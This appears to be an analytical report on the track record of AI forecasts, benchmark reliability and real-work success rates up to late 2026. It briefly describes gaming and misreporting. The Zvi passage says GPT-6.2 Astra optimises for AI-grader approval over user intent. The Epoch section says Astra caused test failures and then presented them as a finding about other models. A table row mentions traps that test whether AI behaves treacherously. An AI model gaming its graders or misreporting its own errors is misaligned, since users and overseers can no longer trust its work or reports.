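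The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The blog counts this forecast as a miss. In 2025, LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040.

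The blog gives two possible explanations for the repeated misses. AI capabilities are closely related, so the misses may amount to one large error, which need not continue. Alternatively, superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, and this method may work badly for AI. Both explanations fit the same few years of faster-than-expected progress, so nobody can yet tell which is right.

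A forecaster can't easily correct an AI system's forecasts by telling it to assume fast progress. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. About a year ago, AI systems also did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a limit on training runs would affect later progress. The Institute is preparing a new test of this.

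## How published scenarios compare with events

A survey respondent forecasts one score or one date per question. A scenario writer also has to describe what companies, governments and the public will do, and how one event leads to the next. Readers can therefore compare how well the same person forecast technology, business and politics.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible story of 2022 that he could, assumed it had happened, and continued the same way year by year to 2026. He expected real events to depart from the story quickly.

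*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of his claims about 2022 to 2024. A year later, Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the whole story with Kokotajlo. This table gives some of the main claims and how they turned out:

| Year | Technology | Products, politics and society |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots: right | The chatbots are fun but erratic: right |
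| 2023 | The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars: roughly right | Revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year: right |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model: disputed | The chip shortage eases: wrong. AI propaganda spreads widely: mostly wrong. The US and China fight over chips: right, but this began in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger: right. AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts: happened in 2022 | Researchers set traps to see whether AI will behave treacherously, and the results are confusing: right |
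| 2026 | AI assistants can do serious work: right | People play video games with their assistants: wrong. The internet splits into separate political territories: wrong |

The 2025 review judged 7 of 9 claims about 2022 fully correct, 5 of 10 about 2023, and 7 of 16 about 2024. Its author had the impression that specific technical claims had done better than claims about society.

Kokotajlo's explanation of his method suggests why. For the technology, he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can be turned into one that writes it, then one that writes notes to itself before answering, and then a group of models that check each other's work. He had no such sequence for politics. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to favour the left in their moderation decisions, and he assumed they would continue to do so, using AI. Instead, moderation became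 unfashionable and some companies switched sides. He also mentioned Kamala Harris's election in passing.

Kokotajlo was sometimes right about an outcome but wrong about its cause. He thought AI assistants would emerge when developers trained language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on maths, coding and web research. He told Collier that he should have made more rough estimates of costs and revenue, because processing video is expensive and a chatbot that plays Minecraft with its users wouldn't bring in much more revenue.

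He greatly underestimated how quickly training would become more efficient. Drawing on Cotra's forecasts, he assumed that by 2025 developers would need a tenth of the compute they had needed in 2020 to train a comparable model. If efficiency tripled each year, as in the data Crox used, they would have needed only about 1/243 of the 2020 amount. This may be one reason the 2025 review found the story too pessimistic about capabilities.

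### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for a much more detailed scenario, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superhuman AI during 2027. The authors included many numbers so that they could later check their work. They score each number by its pace, which is the time the scenario took to reach a value divided by the time it actually took, as in the valuation example earlier.

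These were some of the results when AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025:

| Item | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2, assuming steady gains |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead | 1.04 |
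| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Already noticeable in April 2025 | Lower than the authors had thought | 0.17 |

The time-horizon result depends on which version of the forecast one uses. A published graph of the forecast contained an error, and the pace measured against its curve was only 0.66.

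The 0.17 for research speed-up is also misleading on its own. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. The speed-up then grew at about the rate they expected, but because it started from a lower level, their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for April. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, its author argued that this item matters most because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had probably graded it too harshly.

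The headline figure of about 65% came from averaging the categories. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project rejected those higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and the group is most uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute will make a model.

By July 2026 it had raised the estimate to about 75%, citing new data. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations had caught up. The leading companies were close to the $1 trillion that *AI 2027* gave for April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some old compute predictions and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly. The rise from 65% therefore reflects a change in what they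 measured as well as faster progress.

AI 2027 overestimated the size of the largest training runs. In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes a model called Agent-1 in late 2025, trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A forecaster who thought good coding agents required that much compute would have predicted them later than they arrived.

The predictions without numbers were mostly right for 2025. Agents that book trips or order food appeared but found few users, while coding agents became useful. The leading US companies were closer together than expected, at zero to two months apart instead of three to nine.

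The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did worse. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that this had probably not happened, though the scenario's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the four months estimated from ECI scores. The largest error was in the forecast of public concern about AI, which hadn't risen in the poll the authors chose. As in Kokotajlo's earlier story, the forecasts of what governments and the public would do were less accurate than those about technology.

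The scenario's accuracy about 2025 and 2026 would be only weak evidence that its later events will happen. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower, messier change mostly agree about what happens before strong AGI arrives. Lifland thinks some evidence will favor one view over the other before then, but accepts that there may be no obvious proof.

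Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates repeatedly. *AI 2027* described the year they thought most likely, but even in April 2025 their median dates were somewhat later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. In August he moved it to November 2027. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's disputed estimate to put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. In February, it had been the item furthest behind.

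### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He predicted AGI by 2027, enormous data centres and a race between the United States and China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" forecast that the largest training cluster would have the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million, so the 2026 forecast was right. The 2028 figure will be harder to reach. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million in January 2028, and it would have to grow 2.7-fold by the end of that year to reach 10 million.

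He also assumed that training compute and efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 10-fold a year. This is close to the 10.7-fold growth implied by Crox's data and much better than Cotra's 2020 estimate, although growth could be as high as 50-fold a year on Epoch AI's latest figures for compute and efficiency. The largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which was released a little over two years later. At his assumed rate for training compute, it would have grown 15-fold.

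Capability forecasts are harder to grade. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability, so the forecast could be called a success if AGI arrives by then but not clearly a failure if it doesn't. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts his predictions on capability trends, scaling and capital spending as on track, leaves AGI by 2027 open, and marks one prediction as clearly wrong. He expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall behind, but the scorecard puts those from DeepSeek and Qwen only about three to six months behind the frontier.

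These verdicts aren't very independent of AI companies or of one another. Jamie Harris had Claude, Anthropic's model, do most of the analysis for an earlier review, *How did Leo do* (2026), and a reader then corrected the review's figure for Anthropic's revenue. The scorecard began as a comment on that review.

### Cotra's yearly forecasts

Ajeya Cotra makes numerical forecasts and scores them herself. In her December 2024 answers to the AI Digest survey, she overestimated almost every benchmark score except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the result was about $30 billion. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that this reversed the usual pattern, in which people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

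Cotra's median forecasts for the end of 2026, mentioned earlier, were an ECI score of 169 and a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. The best ECI score was 154 when she made the forecasts, so she expected a gain of 15 points. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain that size corresponds to a tenfold increase in time horizon, from 4.8 hours to about 48, which is twice her median. The conversion is rough, but she could have used it to see that at least one of the medians was probably off.

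She also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, giving five of them an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. On average, five of the ten should then come true by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
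| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: on track | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not yet |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not yet |
| Maths | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | Write a publishable paper from scratch: disputed |

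Cotra thinks AI progress on her chosen tasks is 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Progress is furthest ahead of her forecast in maths and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

The disputed maths paper shows how much one ruling can matter. If Cotra counts it as a success for AI, her squared error on that question is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and otherwise it is 0.04. That difference changes her average over all ten questions by 0.06, which is large for a Brier score. She leaned towards counting it as a success, which makes her forecast look worse.

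### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In October he said the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with.

His original statement wasn't limited to those companies. If it referred to all software developers, it was wrong. If it referred only to Anthropic, whether it was right depends on which code counts. Suppose that for every 100 lines added to a company's products, AI writes 60 of them, plus 400 lines of scripts that engineers run once and throw away. AI then writes 92% of all the code but only 60% of the code the company keeps. Neither percentage measures how much work remains for people, who may still decide what to build and check whether it works.

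### Two sceptics, scored the same way

In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn an A on at least five out of six of his midterms by early 2029. In March 2023, GPT-4 earned an A on one. That result didn't settle the bet, but Caplan had badly underestimated how fast models would improve.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, did better with his predictions for 2025. He wrote that there would be no AGI that year and that AI agents would be far from reliable except perhaps in narrow uses. Both predictions were broadly correct. But *AI 2027* also called the agents of 2025 unreliable in practice, and its authors gave themselves credit for this, so the prediction about agents isn't evidence that either side understood the technology better.

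The 2025 review of Kokotajlo's story offers a standard for comparing such claims. It gives each one 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 2 means that experts already agreed and 5 means that there was no trend to go on, and multiplies the two. The scores here are rough judgements on that scale:

| Forecast | Correctness | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: AI solves the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | 2 | 3 | 6 |
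| Amodei: AI writes 90% of all code by September 2025 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same forecast, for Anthropic only | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Caplan: no AI earns the required As by early 2029 | Probably 0 | 3 | Probably 0 |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Marcus: agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses in 2025 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 over all his graded claims, which is lower than Marcus's score for two fairly safe claims. A bold forecast gets no points on this scale if it fails, so a forecaster can score well by making only cautious claims.

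Early scoring also puts sceptics at a disadvantage, because a forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong long before it can be proved right. Caplan could lose his bet at any time but couldn't win it before 2029. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Events can prove it wrong within a year or two, but confirming its forecast would take much longer.

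### Kind grading and selective memory

Graders have a lot of freedom when a claim is vague. One of the 35 claims in the 2025 review is that in 2022 "the hype is building", which is hard to get wrong. The reviewer spent about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition. When he had o3-mini grade some of the same claims, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, though the model couldn't search the web.

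Careful readers can disagree about whether a fairly specific prediction came true. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The reviewer considered this one of Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it among the things that didn't happen. Kokotajlo had also put the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The reviewer supported this figure with a model that had used less than a tenth as many, until a reader suggested a better example.

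Partial successes give graders still more room. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts. This table shows how the choice of rule changes its success rate and Kokotajlo's:

| | Only full successes count | Partial successes count half | Partial successes count fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's claims for 2022–2024 | 54% | 67% | 80% |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

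A success rate therefore means little unless the grader publishes the rule and the individual verdicts.

People also remember forecasters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, "He got it all right." The next paragraph lists exceptions, namely the chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to present Kokotajlo's record favourably.

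Few people remember the bold forecasts that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* records one user's forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, by the end of 2025, but the best score it lists is 37.2%. Another forecaster wrongly expected a small, continuously learning model to match GPT-4 within six months.

Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a scenario from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate, but hardly anyone had written one with that much detail. With so few scenarios, luck is a weaker explanation for why his looks prescient. If 200 people had each published one with a 2% chance of looking prescient by luck, about four would look prescient now, and readers would hear mainly about those four.

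*AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill, because readers were already paying attention to him when he published it and would have noticed a failure. By its authors' own grading, events have moved at 65% to 90% of the pace it predicted, which is a good result for a scenario that many readers had dismissed as science fiction.

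## What test scores leave out

A forecaster can predict a test score exactly and still be wrong about what AI systems can do. The test may contain faulty questions, or its designers may replace it before the forecast date. Even a sound test can leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult.

### Faulty questions and full marks

Three of the forecasts described earlier put the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, at 85% to 88% by dates between mid-2025 and the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below all three forecasts. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems but had its solutions to those 82 rejected would score about 84%, so the forecast scores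 may have been out of reach for a model that hadn't seen the answers. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores.

The tests also pass work that people wouldn't accept. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. If the same were true of the model that scored 80.9%, maintainers would accept its work on about 40% of the problems. OpenAI now considers the benchmark useless for measuring coding ability.

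FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI fixed in a corrected version released in June 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but that was on the uncorrected version. Nobody knows what the same models would have scored on the corrected version.

Models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath in 14 months. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the 43 problems in the corrected set, a score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

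Epoch AI now reviews other organisations' benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced eight of these reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and reached no verdict on the other four because their developers had published too little information.

### Different tests under the same name

Revising a test can make progress look like decline. At the end of 2025, the best score on OSWorld, which tests how well AI can use a computer, was 72.6%. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. A chart that labeled all three scores "OSWorld" would appear to show AI gaining nearly 11 points in five months and then losing them by September.

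The same thing happened to an index within a week. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that combines several benchmarks. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* lists the scores it gave two models as it went through three versions in September:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
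| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Neither model changed, but Fable lost 13 points and its whole lead. Artificial Analysis had dropped a saturated science test, added harder tasks and given more weight to questions it keeps secret so models can't memorise the answers. The changes are sensible, but a forecast of "70 on the index by 2028" means little unless the forecaster specifies the version of the index.

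A model can get very different scores on the same version of a test depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing how much of the earlier interaction the model can still see.

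Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% in July, so the best score rose by either 33 or 70 points in six weeks. ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare models, and a forecaster extending a trend should too. But if capability means what a system can do when someone sets it up well, 99.9% may be the better figure.

The choice matters even more when an index converts scores into capability. For a benchmark with a slope of 2, as in the earlier example, the ECI's S-curve would put the two results 3.2 capability units apart, even though they came from the same model on the same day. At 0.55 units a year, that gap equals almost six years of progress.

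Comparisons between companies have similar problems. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with partial credit. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because a different model had handled the other nine. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, full credit on the other nine would raise its score by 3.7 points, two-thirds of the gap, and no credit would lower it by the same amount.

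### An audit of the evidence

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, but concluded that the public data couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. Only seven of the 62 systems in his audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. All 35 open models have compute estimates, but METR had measured none of their time horizons. Most of the closed models, including all of those from 2026, have no public compute estimate.

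Much of the evidence also comes from METR, whose time horizons make up 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These share tasks, scoring rules and human timings, so if METR's task lengths are wrong, all 52 results are wrong. Costa calculates that the audit's sources are about as varied as 1.85 equally represented sources. He included many time horizons because he wanted to relate them to compute, so METR's share would be lower in a broader collection. Still, AI forecasts, including several discussed earlier, rely heavily on METR's results.

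Costa also compared METR's old and new task suites, using seven models that METR had measured on both. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Ten doublings, about three years' growth at the old suite's rate since 2024, would therefore become twelve, making the forecast time horizon four times as long. METR describes such a change as a natural result of updating its tasks without rigid selection criteria. Seven models are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

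### Why no capability scale has equal units

To say that AI progress has doubled in speed, forecasters need a measure of capability with equal units, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming, but no existing measure has them.

Test scores usually show who is better, but not by how much. A pupil who scores 80 in a maths exam isn't twice as good at maths as one who scores 40, and the last ten points may be much harder to earn than the first ten.

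The ECI's S-curve is meant to correct for this. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% equals one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% equals two. These sizes depend on the curve's shape, which the researchers chose because it is conventional. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but give different sizes. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

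Time horizons are measured in hours, but an hour of task length doesn't necessarily represent a fixed amount of ability. METR's estimates rose from 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In hours, that increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI, but in doublings it was less than a fifth of the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

Costa's audit gives a similar example, using six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The scores rose at almost the same rate on both tests when he transformed them with the kind of S-curve the ECI uses, but twice as fast on MMLU-Pro when he took their logarithms instead.

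The ECI and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster at about the same time in 2024, but they are weaker evidence that capabilities accelerated than two independent measures would be. Both depend on tasks that researchers selected to distinguish between the models of the day, and developers trained their models on similar tasks. A change in the tests or in what developers trained for could have made both measures rise faster.

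Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by asking when something will happen instead of how much capability will grow. Whether a model will solve a given set of problems by June 2028 doesn't depend on the size of an ECI point, whereas a claim such as "progress is twice as fast" does. METR attached a related warning to its estimate for Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR thinks the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

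### Why verifiable tasks have improved fastest

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can mark a million attempts at a coding problem quickly and cheaply. A person who took ten minutes to mark each attempt would need about 83 working years. Developers have therefore been able to train much more on code and maths than on work that someone has to read and judge.

Benchmark designers want cheap, objective marking, so they mostly choose tasks that can be scored automatically. Any task with a reliable automatic score can also be used to train models, and AI companies have more money and staff for building such tasks than benchmark designers do. This makes it hard to build an automatic test that doesn't overstate a model's general ability.

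Developers can also use another AI model as the judge, but the trained model may then learn to produce whatever scores well with the judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra. He says the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative. That feedback came from people who chose to comment, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

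Ordinary work has other features that METR's tests mostly leave out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. None of METR's original tasks involve working or competing with other agents. Few require a model to use a limited resource carefully, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that at work it often isn't clear which task needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

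Success rates on real work have been rising along with results on METR's benchmark, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often its models succeed at tasks from its own research, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person. It updated the figures in November with a revised method and a longer series. In October, models completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March.

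The rate doubled in seven months, but it is still far below what METR's results suggest. On METR's curve, a model with a 40-hour time horizon should succeed at about 90% of tasks that take a person around three hours.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so there is no trend to extend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from the companies' data that Google's models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for failures the model didn't cause.

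These are the most realistic data available for AI research, since nobody designed the tasks as a test. That also makes them hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the models. The success rate will rise more slowly than ability if researchers hand over harder tasks as the models improve, and faster if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

### Work that people judge

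Epoch AI avoided the problem of changing tasks by giving six models the same 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Only a score of 100% on a task would mean Epoch AI could safely hand it over.

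The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

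AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing these jobs, since models may have met the easier requirements first. A model also has to meet every requirement to complete a task. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per requirement it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 97% in 74%. A forecaster who tracked only the number of completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise.

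Epoch AI has already removed one task, basic chart-making, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, though, the average score will understate progress.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees. METR's November results on tasks that require judgement are consistent with this.

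AI agents' success rate on freelance work is similarly low but growing fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and count it as a success if it is at least as good. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, roughly twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

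Part of that gain came from the Center for AI Safety's upgrades to the software around the models. Even so, a sixfold rise in eight months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only where a program can check the answer, though the failure rate was still 84%.

### Naam's claim that the gap is growing

Naam concludes from the company data that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. He converts ECI scores into 80% time horizons and finds them 33 times as long as the tasks models complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The gap is more than 100-fold for *AI 2027*'s original scenario. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks that models complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

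Much of the gap may come from who is timed, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people familiar with the project. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need, adjusting for this alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

The gap also depends on which success rate is used for the comparison. If OpenAI's tasks follow METR's curve, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% success rate at about 2 hours and 20 minutes. METR's figure of 40 hours is 17 times that, about half the gap that Naam finds at an 80% success rate. Familiarity with the project could explain most or even all of a 17-fold gap.

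The 80% length is especially sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with how long a task is. A researcher may ask for something impossible, or a tool may break. This table keeps the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46% and assumes METR's curve for the rest, with invented shares of such failures:

| Tasks that fail whatever their length | Length at which 80% succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28 minutes |
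| 5% | 23 minutes |
| 10% | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 8 minutes |

If researchers trusted the models more and gave them vaguer requests, such failures could rise from 10% to 15%. The 80% length would then halve, even though the models completed as many two-to-four-hour tasks as before. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove these failures, and he says that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That seems right for the level, because the gap would still be 19-fold with 28 minutes instead of 16.

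Naam's claim about growth is less secure. On the same curve, the rise from 23% to 46% means the 50% length grew from about 42 minutes in March to 2 hours and 20 minutes in October, doubling every four months, which is close to METR's 3.6. The slow growth he found at 80% and the fast growth at 50% can both be real if the models are getting better at long tasks but still fail a persistent share of short ones. He also has only four months of data from one company, because Google's chart has no trend and Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

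The forecasters Naam criticises had expected some gap. He acknowledges that METR knew an expert might finish its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed, and that *AI 2027* said real tasks could lag well behind the benchmark. He also concedes that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months instead, it would take almost three years.

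For a forecast to 2029, the growth rate on real work matters more than the present gap. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% length would reach about 270 hours by October 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, 9 hours if it doubled every seven months, and 2 hours if it doubled every year. After one year, it would be about 160, 52 or 32 minutes, so forecasters could use OpenAI's monthly figures to tell the three rates apart by late 2027, provided the company doesn't change its method again.

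## Products, prices and revenue

A company still has to turn a system that can do useful work into a product people will pay for. It has to design an interface, make the system reliable enough for customers to trust, and set a price that covers the cost of running it. It also needs legal permission, a way to reach buyers, and a product they prefer to those of its rivals.

Modest doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about whether the product will succeed. This table estimates the chance that one company's maths tutor, the example from the first section, will have a million paying families by the end of 2029. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

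| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A model can work out why a pupil is stuck | 90% | 90% |
| It is reliable enough to use without a teacher | 80% | 72% |
| It costs less to run than parents will pay | 90% | 65% |
| The law allows the company to sell it for use by children | 85% | 55% |
| The app is easy to use and parents hear about it | 75% | 41% |
| A million families want to pay for it | 50% | 21% |
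| No rival takes those customers first | 70% | 14% |

A forecaster who is 90% sure of the capability should therefore give this product only a 14% chance. Even certainty about the capability would raise the forecast only to 16%.

It is much safer to forecast that some product will succeed than that a particular one will. If companies could build ten products on the same capability, each with an independent 14% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be almost 80%.

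### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was based on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI had trained the model further for conversation and put it in a free chat window. The research behind ChatGPT went back decades, as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) explains.

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. According to a Forbes account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, and returned to it only when those tools failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes. The team then prepared the launch in ten days, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*.

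Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Even over one week, the most optimistic forecast was at least ten times too low.

The often-repeated figure of 100 million users within two months is less certain. It came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Two people with knowledge of the data said at the time that there were more than 30 million users after two months, a figure Willison considers more reliable.

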